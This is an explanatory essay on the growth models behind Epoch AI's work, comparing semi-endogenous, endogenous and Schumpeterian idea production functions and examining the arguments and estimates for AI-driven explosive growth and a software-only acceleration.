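# Epoch AI's growth models and its choice between endogenous and semi-endogenous growth

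## The two growth models and why Epoch uses the semi-endogenous one

Epoch AI is a research institute that studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and what it could do to the economy. Three of its works deal with economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weigh the arguments that AI could make world output grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to measure how much progress a given amount of research produces. *GATE* (2025) presents a simulation model in which investment in AI leads to automation and higher output, which feeds back into investment. All three base their account of technological progress on the same branch of growth theory, in which progress comes from research and each further step takes more research than the last.

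### The idea production function

An economy's output can grow because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Economists measure the second source as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and they use it as their usual yardstick for technology. An idea production function is an equation for how fast that yardstick rises. Epoch uses the form that the economist Charles Jones (1995) introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

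(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. E is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so at λ = 0.5, doubling their number speeds progress up by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further proportional progress gets harder as technology advances. At β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

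The returns to research, r, is the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. Growth is steady only if rising research effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which happens when technology grows r times as fast as research effort. So in the long run, doubling research effort multiplies technology by 2^r.

Economists disagree about β. In the model that Paul Romer published in 1990, β is 0 and λ is 1, so research never gets harder and a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Economists call this growth fully endogenous because people's choices within the economy, such as how much to spend on research, determine the long-run growth rate. In Jones's model, β is above 0. This growth is called semi-endogenous because it still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and so ultimately on population growth, which the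 model does not explain.

The same increase in research effort has very different effects in the two cases. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates an r of about 0.32 for the US economy. With that r, if research effort jumps to ten times its old path and stays there, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, leaving technology 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times higher than it would have been. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the same jump makes growth ten times faster permanently.

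The models also differ when the number of researchers stops growing. In Romer's, technology keeps growing at the rate it had reached, while in Jones's it keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. That rate takes 1/(β × the starting growth rate) years to fall to half its starting value. If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 means a β of about 3.1, and growth that starts at 1 per cent a year falls to 0.5 per cent after 32 years and 0.25 per cent after 96.

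The papers use φ in two senses, which can confuse readers. Jones writes his equation for the absolute increase in technology, dA/dt = L^λ · A^φ, where L is the number of researchers and the constant is left out. Dividing by A turns A^φ into A^(φ−1), so β is 1 minus his φ, and Romer's case is φ = 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use φ to mean β in their main text, but use it in Jones's sense in their appendix on population growth. A φ of 0.8 would therefore mean a β of 0.8 in the main text and 0.2 in the appendix.

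The word "endogenous" can also mislead, because Epoch often applies it to both families. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces Jones's equation as a tool of endogenous growth theory, and the E in *GATE* stands for "Endogenous" although the abstract calls the growth model semi-endogenous. Economists commonly use the word this way too, since in both families growth comes from research inside the model. Readers therefore can't infer the value of β from the label on an Epoch paper.

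### Research effort rose and growth did not

The equation allows either model. As Erdil and colleagues point out, Romer's endogenous model is the special case β = 0, λ = 1. Epoch adopts the semi-endogenous model by setting β above zero, mainly because of evidence from the twentieth century.

If Romer's case held, an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones observed that this had not happened in rich countries. Ha and Howitt (2006) reject his alternative but accept the observation. In *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, they note that the number of US scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no increase in the growth of TFP or output per person.

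In a 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity, which they define as TFP growth divided by the number of researchers. Under Romer's assumption, it should stay constant. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing US investment in "intellectual property products", mostly R&D, by the average pay of highly educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. From the 1930s to the 2000s, that number rose by a factor of 23 while TFP growth fell by a little less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year.

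Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also falls within single product lines. They checked this because the extra researchers might all have gone into new lines, while effort and progress within each line stayed the same. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In seed breeding, research productivity falls by about 5 per cent a year. It also falls in more than 85 per cent of the firms they sampled.

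*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual reading of such figures. It uses data on the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remained after controlling for patents declined.

Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, however. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, calculates that if the US patent stock measured knowledge, output per worker should have grown by 4.3 per cent a year between 1980 and 2014, but it grew by 1.6 per cent. And Jones's equation describes productivity, not the number of inventions. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper.

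The new finding affects how to interpret β more than whether it exceeds zero. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets that have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. If that is right, part of the measured β reflects American business conditions, so it is less clear that the same number would apply to research done by AI.

### Three predictions about history

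Erdil and Besiroglu add a longer historical case, listing three patterns that the semi-endogenous model should produce and that they think the record shows.

The first is that growth sped up in the centuries when technology limited population size. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth accelerated. They acknowledge a dispute over how good the data are and how well such models fit them. But even perfect data on this acceleration could not be used to choose between Jones's model and Romer's, because Romer's also produces it, and does so more easily because new ideas don't get harder to find in his model.

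The second pattern better distinguishes the two models. In the middle of the twentieth century, world growth stopped rising around the time population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. Jones's model predicts this, while Romer's predicts that growth would have kept rising because the number of researchers was still increasing.

The third is a ceiling on long-run output growth. Human population growth is limited, so output growth should have stayed within the same order of magnitude as the fastest population growth, around 3 per cent a year. An appendix derives the ceiling and puts output growth at about 1.5 times population growth, but the derivation contains a slip.

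The appendix's model has output Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), with capital K, labour L and α = 0.3. (Part of the labour force does research, a detail that does not affect growth rates if the part is constant.) Population grows at a rate n, and the appendix sets λ at 0.2 and Jones's φ at 0.8. That makes r equal to 1, so technology also grows at n. From the production function,

growth of Y = growth of A + α · (growth of K) + (1−α) · n

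In a steady state, capital and output must grow at the same rate, because capital accumulates from a fixed share of output. Putting the growth of Y in place of the growth of K and solving gives

growth of Y = (growth of A)/(1−α) + n = n/0.7 + n ≈ 2.4n

The appendix gets the same 2.4n for capital. But its formula for output multiplies the growth of technology by 1−α and leaves out the growth of the workforce. This gives 1.43n, which the appendix rounds up to 1.5n. With these parameter values, 1.43n happens to be the growth of output per person.

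The argument still holds after the correction, because it depends only on a rough similarity. With population growing at 2 per cent a year, the correction raises the ceiling from about 3 per cent to just under 5. The correct formula also gives Epoch's figure if r is 0.32, the value in the review's main text, rather than 1, the value the appendix implies. Output then grows at 0.32n/0.7 + n, or about 1.5n.

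A bigger weakness is that the ceiling holds only in a steady state, and the rich countries have not been in one. With r at 0.32, steady-state output per person grows at only 0.46n, which is less than half a per cent a year if population grows at 1 per cent. US output per person has grown at around 2 per cent. Jones's model can explain the gap, because research effort grew much faster than population, at 4.3 per cent a year by the measure of Bloom and colleagues. But the share of people in research cannot rise for ever. Ha and Howitt note that, in a later model of Jones's, temporary factors of this kind account for about 80 per cent of US growth in the second half of the twentieth century. If so much growth came from outside the steady state, we can infer little about a steady-state ceiling from the observed maximum.

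### The Schumpeterian alternative

Jones's is one of two repairs to Romer's model. The other keeps β at zero and changes what counts as effort. As an economy grows, so does the number of its products, and research spreads more thinly across them. What matters is then research per product:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · (E/Q)^λ

Q is the number of products, which rises in proportion to population. Economists call these models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as the replacement of old products by better ones. Ten times as many researchers in an economy ten times as large produce the same growth rate as before, so the fact that contradicted Romer's model doesn't contradict this one. The model is still fully endogenous in the long run, because growth continues when population stops growing, and a country that devotes a larger share of its resources to research grows faster permanently.

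Ha and Howitt argue that the US record fits this version better. The growth rate of the research workforce fell more than threefold between the early 1950s and 2000. In Jones's model, TFP growth should eventually have fallen as a result, but it had not. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of GDP from 1957 to 2000, roughly the constant share that Schumpeterian models require for steady growth.

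Most of the statistical literature favours Schumpeterian models. Of the 17 studies that Herzer reviews, nine favour them and one favours semi-endogenous models. Three support a hybrid in which the number of products grows more slowly than the population and ideas still get harder to find. Of the other four, three have results that fit none of these models, and one only provides evidence against semi-endogenous growth.

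Herzer thinks much of this evidence is unsound, partly because many of the studies rely on patents and partly because two series that both drift upwards can look related when they are not. His tests instead use counts of researchers from 1981 to 2014. Jones's theory implies a stable long-run relationship between TFP and the number of researchers, while the Schumpeterian theory implies that researchers are a stable share of employment. Herzer finds the stable relationship but not the stable share, both in the United States and in a panel of 19 other OECD countries. His US estimate of r is 0.37, close to Bloom's 0.32, but his estimate for the other countries is only about 0.17.

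Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, also finds evidence against fully endogenous models, using US data from 1953 to 2018. His results support several other types, including semi-endogenous models, and he forecasts that the US productivity slowdown will continue for decades. That slowdown weakens one of Ha and Howitt's best arguments, that semi-endogenous theory kept predicting a decline that never came.

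The newer tests somewhat favour Jones's model but don't settle the question. The results depend heavily on whether one measures research effort by the number of researchers, whose share of employment has risen, or by R&D spending, whose share of GDP held fairly steady in Ha and Howitt's data. Herzer reports that his analysis supports neither theory when he measures effort by spending adjusted for general inflation.

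The other difficulty is that the data cover too short a period. Herzer's US estimates put β at about 0.34, much lower than in the example above, because his λ is only 0.13. At that β, growth of 1 per cent a year would take about 290 years to halve once the number of researchers stopped rising. His estimates for the other countries imply about 1,400 years. Nobody can observe such a slow decline in 34 years of data, so an economy with a β that small would look much like one with a β of zero over that period.

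### How much weight Epoch gives the rivals

Erdil and Besiroglu say little about the Schumpeterian models. They cite Herzer and an earlier version of Kruse-Andersen's paper as evidence that the semi-endogenous model fits recent data better than others. They do not mention that most of the studies in Herzer's review reach the opposite conclusion, and they do not cite Ha and Howitt.

Erdil and Besiroglu are more open to theories that emphasize institutions. Economists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu think the rules under which people trade, own and govern are more fundamental to growth than the number of people having ideas. If so, a vast AI workforce might achieve much less than the equation implies. Erdil and Besiroglu think it "might still be appropriate to put some weight" on such theories, though they don't say how much, and to be less confident that a larger workforce alone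 would bring explosive growth. They still consider their argument strong in the absence of more specific critiques, even if the semi-endogenous model turns out to be a poor account of economic history, and they call it "moderately strong evidence" for explosive growth. The first open question they list is whether some rival theory of economic history is equally plausible, and what it would imply about advanced AI.

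## The 2023 review: three arguments for explosive growth and the objections

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but not directly into more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to do human work would remove this limit, and give three arguments that world output could then grow explosively. They define explosive growth as a year in which output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent, so a rebound from a crash does not count. Only the argument from increasing returns uses an idea production function.

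### Increasing returns

If AI can do all human work, output is Y = A · K^d, where A is technology and K is everything that reinvestment can increase, including the computers that run AI workers. The exponent d measures returns to scale on these inputs, so doubling K with technology fixed multiplies output by 2^d.

If the economy spends constant shares of its output, Y, on research and on K, both kinds of spending rise in proportion to output. In the long run, technology scales as Y^r, where r is the returns to research, and K contributes a factor of Y^d. Doubling both research effort and K therefore multiplies output by 2^(r+d). If r + d is above 1, output more than doubles, which funds a larger expansion in the next round, so the growth rate keeps rising. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If r + d is exactly 1, growth is steady,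 and if it is below 1, growth slows.

With the r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, d only has to exceed 0.68. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu says he expects d to be close to 1 because a firm can copy its existing production process and get about twice the output. New ideas then have to add only a little. At d = 1, doubling everything multiplies output by 2^1.32, or 2.5.

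In Romer's model β is 0, which makes r = λ/β infinite, so the condition holds for any d above zero. The condition is harder to meet in the semi-endogenous model, so Epoch's conclusion that full automation leads to hyperbolic growth doesn't depend on choosing that model.

The choice between endogenous and semi-endogenous growth does affect how soon explosive growth arrives. In the review's model, the growth rate eventually rises in proportion to Y^((r+d−1)/(1/β+d)). With d = 1, r = 0.32 and λ = 1, that exponent is 0.24, so a tenfold rise in output raises the growth rate by only 75 per cent. At that pace, a semi-endogenous economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 124 years to reach 30 per cent. In Romer's case, with λ = 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, and going from 3 to 30 per cent takes 30 years. If the semi-endogenous economy starts at 10 per cent instead, it reaches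 30 per cent in about 28 years. Whether explosive growth happens this century therefore depends heavily on how fast output grows soon after automation, which r + d alone doesn't determine.

### A growing stock of digital workers

The next argument addresses that starting speed, with technology held constant. Output is A · L^0.7 · K^0.3, where L now counts human and AI workers together and K is other capital. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on AI workers, at c dollars each, and on machines. Long-run growth is fastest when AI workers get 70 per cent of the investment, and its rate is then

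g = 0.54 · A · s / c^0.7 ≈ 1,262 · s / c^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu set A using figures for the US economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. For c, they use Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that matching a human brain takes 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The growth rate is then about 1.5 times the saving rate, so an economy that saves 20 per cent of its output grows by 30 per cent a year. Western countries have historically saved about 20 per cent, and several East Asian countries have saved a good deal more.

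The brain estimate is very uncertain. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, near the upper end of Carlsmith's range, a worker costs $150,000. The economy would then have to save all its output to reach 30 per cent growth, and saving 20 per cent would bring only 6 per cent growth.

Some newer figures imply a higher cost than the review estimated, and others a lower one. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. The review based its estimate on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in 2023.

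Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* instead compares the number of tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI's models produce in a day with two measures of a human working day, one based on the speed of human thought and the other on how many tokens GPT-5 uses for software tasks of known length. It estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. The article also applies the brain method, which gives only about 100,000 workers on the same chips, partly because it assumes that chips serving users reach 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, whereas the review assumed 40 per cent.

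Putting these figures through the review's formula, and counting only the price of the chips, gives the last four rows below.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per AI worker | Saving rate for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 review, brain at 10^15 operations per second | $15,000 | 20% |
| 2023 review, brain at 10^16 | $150,000 | 100% |
| GB300 chips, brain at 10^15 | $5,200 | 10% |
| GB300 chips, brain at 10^16 | $52,000 | 48% |
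| Token method, 2025 | $1,800 | 5% |
| Brain method with 2025 chip use | $125,000 | 88% |

The two methods in the 2025 article therefore give results on opposite sides of any plausible saving rate. This difference matters less as costs fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar is growing by 49 per cent a year, which would reduce $125,000 to $15,000 in a little over five years. Software is also improving, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

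Several of the model's simplifications make growth look easier than it would be. The main calculation ignores depreciation, although its hardware price is based on a three-year chip life. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if chips and machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 per cent. Their formula also implies that a two-year investment delay, about the time it takes to build a large AI data centre, raises the required rate from 20 to 32 per cent, though they treat such delays as minor. Chips are also only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts whole servers at 60 per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Physical work would need robots as well.

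The most doubtful simplification is that c stays constant however many AI workers the economy buys. At a 20 per cent saving rate, the United States would spend $2.8 trillion on them in the first year, enough for about 187 million, which is more than its human workforce. Buyers worldwide spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC makes nearly all leading chips, and demand for AI chips drove up memory prices in 2025. A sudden twelvefold increase in orders would raise c sharply, so the formula is a better guide to growth after chip production has expanded than to growth in the first few years.

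### A jump from partial automation

Growth can also be explosive for a while without full automation. Suppose output depends on many tasks, and AI can supply almost unlimited input on all but a fraction f of them. The substitution parameter ρ measures how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back output: the further below zero, the stronger the bottleneck. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ) = (1/f) · f^(1/ρ)

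The factor 1/f arises because people move out of the automated tasks and concentrate on the rest. The other factor is the gain from having abundant input for every task AI can do. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, each factor is 10 and output rises 100-fold. With f = 0.25 and ρ = −2, the factors are 4 and 2, so output rises 8-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US studies that implies a ρ between −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies measure how easily capital replaces labour, which may differ from how easily one task substitutes for another.

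Technology stays fixed here too. The gain happens only once, so its speed matters. At 30 per cent a year, output takes eight years to rise 8-fold and about seventeen and a half to rise 100-fold. If automation takes much longer to produce those gains, average growth stays below the 30 per cent threshold.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited AI input. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, giving the automated tasks ten times their former input raises output only 10-fold, and a hundred times raises it 53-fold. Computing power is far short of supplying such increases. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a worldwide total that could run about 24 million AI workers, on the review's assumptions about chips and brains. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument their least robust.

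Clancy and Besiroglu debated bottlenecks in *The Great Inflection* a few months before the review appeared. Clancy, an economist, describes an extreme case in which invention requires every task and doing more of one can't make up for slowness in another. The formula then simplifies to 1/f, so automating half the tasks only doubles the speed of progress. If 1 per cent of tasks are automated each year while research gets 1 per cent harder, growth stays constant, which is how Clancy explains why a century of automation hasn't accelerated growth. Besiroglu replies that AI could automate many tasks at once, and that computing power, unlike human ingenuity, grows in proportion to investment.

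Economists still disagree about this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent models by Jones and by Jones and Tonetti in which hard-to-improve tasks slow AI-driven growth. It also summarises a semi-endogenous model in which growth can still become infinite if automation advances fast enough. In Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that bottlenecks slowed growth less in simulations than they had expected.

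### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. On their scale, "unlikely" means a 10 to 33 per cent chance and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 per cent.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Huge incentives to deploy it; training gets cheaper | Unlikely |
| Some inputs, such as land, cannot be accumulated | Large unused reserves | Unlikely |
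| Automation is slow | The last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to align with its users' aims | Most tasks would still be open to AI | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Digital workers could still multiply | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Official errors are rarely biased | Unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods | Such goods are too small a share | Very unlikely |
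| Earlier technologies did not speed growth up | None made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are far away | Very unlikely |

Two of these judgements are in tension. In discussing alignment, the authors say that f = 0.25 and ρ = −2 could plausibly block explosive growth. In discussing human-made goods, they use the same values to argue that output would still rise about tenfold, enough for explosive growth if it happened within a decade. Both statements can be true, because an 8-fold rise counts as explosive growth only if it takes less than eight years. The verdict therefore depends on the speed of automation, which neither discussion establishes.

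The objection about statistics has gained some support. An August 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's collection finds that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of Nvidia's US-generated income, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. A 2-point gap would be a serious error if growth were 3 or 4 per cent, but it could hardly hide growth of 30 per cent.

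### Fixed inputs and harder research

Two of the objections directly concern r + d. Inputs that the economy can't accumulate lower d. If land, for example, has a weight of 10 per cent in production and its supply is fixed, d is 0.9. Fixed inputs would need a weight of 32 per cent to bring d down to 0.68.

Erdil and Besiroglu first make a rough estimate from history. Growth sped up about thirtyfold after the agricultural era before slow population growth became a bottleneck. Applying a statistical rule for rare events, they estimate a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up a further tenfold. They lower that figure after looking at particular inputs. Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Built-up land covers 1.5 million of about 100 million habitable square kilometres, so it could expand 67-fold. If land use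 had to grow in proportion to output, growth of 30 per cent a year would use up that land in 16 years, which is long enough for a burst of explosive growth.

It is hardest to judge whether d would stay near its present value. Estimates put the joint returns to labour and capital close to 1, but they come from today's economies, where land and energy are still fairly plentiful. If other inputs substitute poorly for a fixed input, the fixed input's weight rises as it becomes scarce, and d falls as the economy grows. Physical capital might also be slow to build. Against this, the review points to China, where output has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and once by about 15 per cent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that China was catching up from a low base, and copying existing technology is indeed easier than expanding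 at the frontier.

If research is harder than expected, r falls instead. The Foundation for American Innovation expects r to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough, though it gives little direct evidence. Even a smaller fall would matter. With Herzer's estimate of about 0.17 for OECD countries other than the United States, d must exceed 0.83 for growth to be hyperbolic, and Epoch itself later arrived at a lower r for the US economy. The two problems together can prevent hyperbolic growth even when neither would alone. The sum of r and d is 1.12 with r = 0.32 and d = 0.8, and 1.17 with r = 0.17 and d = 1, but with r = 0.17 and d = 0.8 it is 0.97, which is below the threshold of 1.

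Erdil and Besiroglu reply that explosive growth could survive a low r, because the number of digital workers would grow rapidly even without new technology. This reply works if d is close to 1. With technology fixed, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(1−1/d), which is constant at d = 1. At d = 0.9, growth that starts at 60 per cent a year falls to 30 per cent only after output has risen about 500-fold. At d = 0.68, it halves after output has risen just over fourfold. The reply is therefore a good answer to the objection about research alone, but a poor one when that objection is combined with the one about fixed inputs.

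Erdil and Besiroglu also concede elsewhere in the review that explosive growth would be "significantly more difficult" if AI could not speed up research. Without new technology, more workers mainly produce more of the same goods, so explosive growth would require people to want many times as much of them. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that just raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that consumption can keep up, since even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. Erdil and Besiroglu's answer is convincing for housing or medical care, but less so for an economy that has already grown a hundredfold.

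The Foundation's other main criticism is that the review applies increasing returns within particular firms or cities to the whole economy. It points instead to Schumpeterian models, in which a larger AI workforce need not speed up technological progress. Output could still grow at 1/(1−d) times the rate of technology, because accumulable inputs would grow with output. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, growth would be 10 per cent at d = 0.9 and would reach 30 per cent only if d were about 0.97. The choice of theory therefore affects the case for explosive growth more than the case for growth much faster than today's.

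### The overall odds

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which they define as 33 to 66 per cent, given AI that can do nearly all economic tasks. They call estimates below 20 per cent "unreasonably low". Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even.

These odds depend partly on how the objections are related. If the nine were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 9 to 57 per cent chance that none blocks explosive growth. Assigning 20 per cent to each "unlikely" and 5 per cent to each "very unlikely" gives 27 per cent. The review argues that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that all fail. For instance, if large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they might find ways around several bottlenecks at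 once. This is plausible, but the review doesn't estimate how strongly the objections are connected.

In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 per cent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 per cent, under a stricter definition that required growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy expects many small obstacles, such as the time that crops and clinical trials take, to add up, and does not expect any one of them to be decisive.

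He also distrusts growth models this far outside historical experience, because simplifications that are harmless at ordinary growth rates may cause serious errors at 20 or 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same caveat about their own work and take it as a reason to avoid high confidence either way. The caveat applies to both parts of r + d. The 0.32 is for human researchers in an economy growing by a few per cent a year, and the estimates of d come from economies that have never expanded a hundredfold within decades. Clancy takes this as a reason to stay closer to the historical record, while Besiroglu points out that the record includes large accelerations, after the spread of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution.

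## Epoch's estimates of the returns to research

The 2023 review covers the whole economy, but AI could also speed up its own development. If AI systems did all the work of improving AI software, better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would improve the software further. Whether this software-only feedback accelerates depends on the value of r in software research, which Epoch has tried to estimate since 2024.

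### Why the threshold is 1

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given chip can do in an hour. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, so that research effort is E = cA. The idea production function then becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

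If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and if λ is smaller, it slows down. When the two are equal (r = 1), software improves at a constant rate on a fixed stock of chips, much as technology does in Romer's model with a fixed number of researchers.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Suppose λ is 0.4. At r = 0.83, β is 0.48 and each doubling takes about 6 per cent longer. At r = 1.25, β is 0.32 and each takes about 5 per cent less time. The doubling times at r = 1.25 have a finite sum, so if the first doubling takes a year, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after about 18.5 years. The difference is smaller over shorter periods. The first ten doublings take about 13 years at r = 0.83 and 8 years at r = 1.25.

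Setting β to 0, as Romer does, would settle this question in advance, just as it does for the whole economy, because the exponent λ−β would always be positive. In the semi-endogenous equation, the answer depends on the data.

Software efficiency can grow quickly even when r is below 1, if the stock of chips keeps growing. The equation implies that software efficiency then grows r/(1−r) times as fast as the stock of chips in the long run, or about five times as fast at r = 0.83.

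### Chess and four other fields

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each new version plays. The researchers convert these gains into the equivalent increase in computing speed, treating about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. They measure research effort by the number of tests that developers run each day on proposed changes. The data include 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and daily figures for effort.

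Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this shortcut is exact only when both grow at steady rates. Erdil and colleagues fit the whole equation, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They get a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

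Developers may run more tests when progress looks promising, which would distort the estimate. The survey also counts tests rather than programmers, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if the number of AI researchers multiplied while the computing power for tests stayed fixed.

For the other four software fields, the survey had only an average rate of progress over several years. It measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject.

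| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

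Erdil and colleagues had only one growth rate per field, so they had to start from a prior, a range of values considered possible before seeing the data. Their prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrow this range greatly, but most of the resulting medians are close to the values given by the shortcut of dividing growth rates. That shortcut overstated r almost threefold in chess, and a single growth rate isn't enough to tell whether it is also misleading in these fields.

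The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The equation E = cA requires a measure of how many AI researchers a chip can run, but the computer vision figures measure how efficiently systems train, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience they need.

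Epoch AI therefore gives chess the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against a software-only explosion, but still finds it "very plausible" that r exceeds 1 in software. Overall, it concludes that the data are not strong evidence for such an explosion. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware makes better software possible. If so, software might improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips.

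### The US economy again

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to Bloom's data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014. They estimated r at about 0.25, compared with Bloom's 0.32, which makes the condition r + d > 1 for the whole economy slightly harder to meet.

Their more important finding is that the data contain little information about λ and β. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. For estimating the two exponents separately, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. The survey's estimate of λ is not even significantly different from 0 (p = 0.13), the value at which researchers have no effect on productivity.

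Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove US productivity growth must have other reasons to believe it. They add that a reader who rejects this link could justifiably reject Bloom's claim that β is well above zero, and that similar doubts apply to Bloom's other case studies. This weakens the evidence behind Epoch's choice of the semi-endogenous model. But it doesn't support Romer's model, which also requires that adding researchers speeds up growth.

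### Language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published in 2025 in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which gives its authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's. Measuring effort by published research, they estimated an r of about 1.9, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. This measure leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now use widely.

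Their other calculation uses OpenAI's own staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Expressed as continuous rates, the company's computing power grew by 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85, and the efficiency of training language models by 1.1. (A continuous rate of 1.1 means tripling every year.) To combine staff and computing power into one measure of effort, Ho and Whitfill weight them by their shares of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing a share of 59 per cent. A broader calculation gives about 75 per cent, and they use 67 per cent. Assuming steady growth,

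r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The same technology therefore falls above or below the threshold depending on which of two reasonable measures of effort is used. The OpenAI figure may be too low because it excludes academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r.

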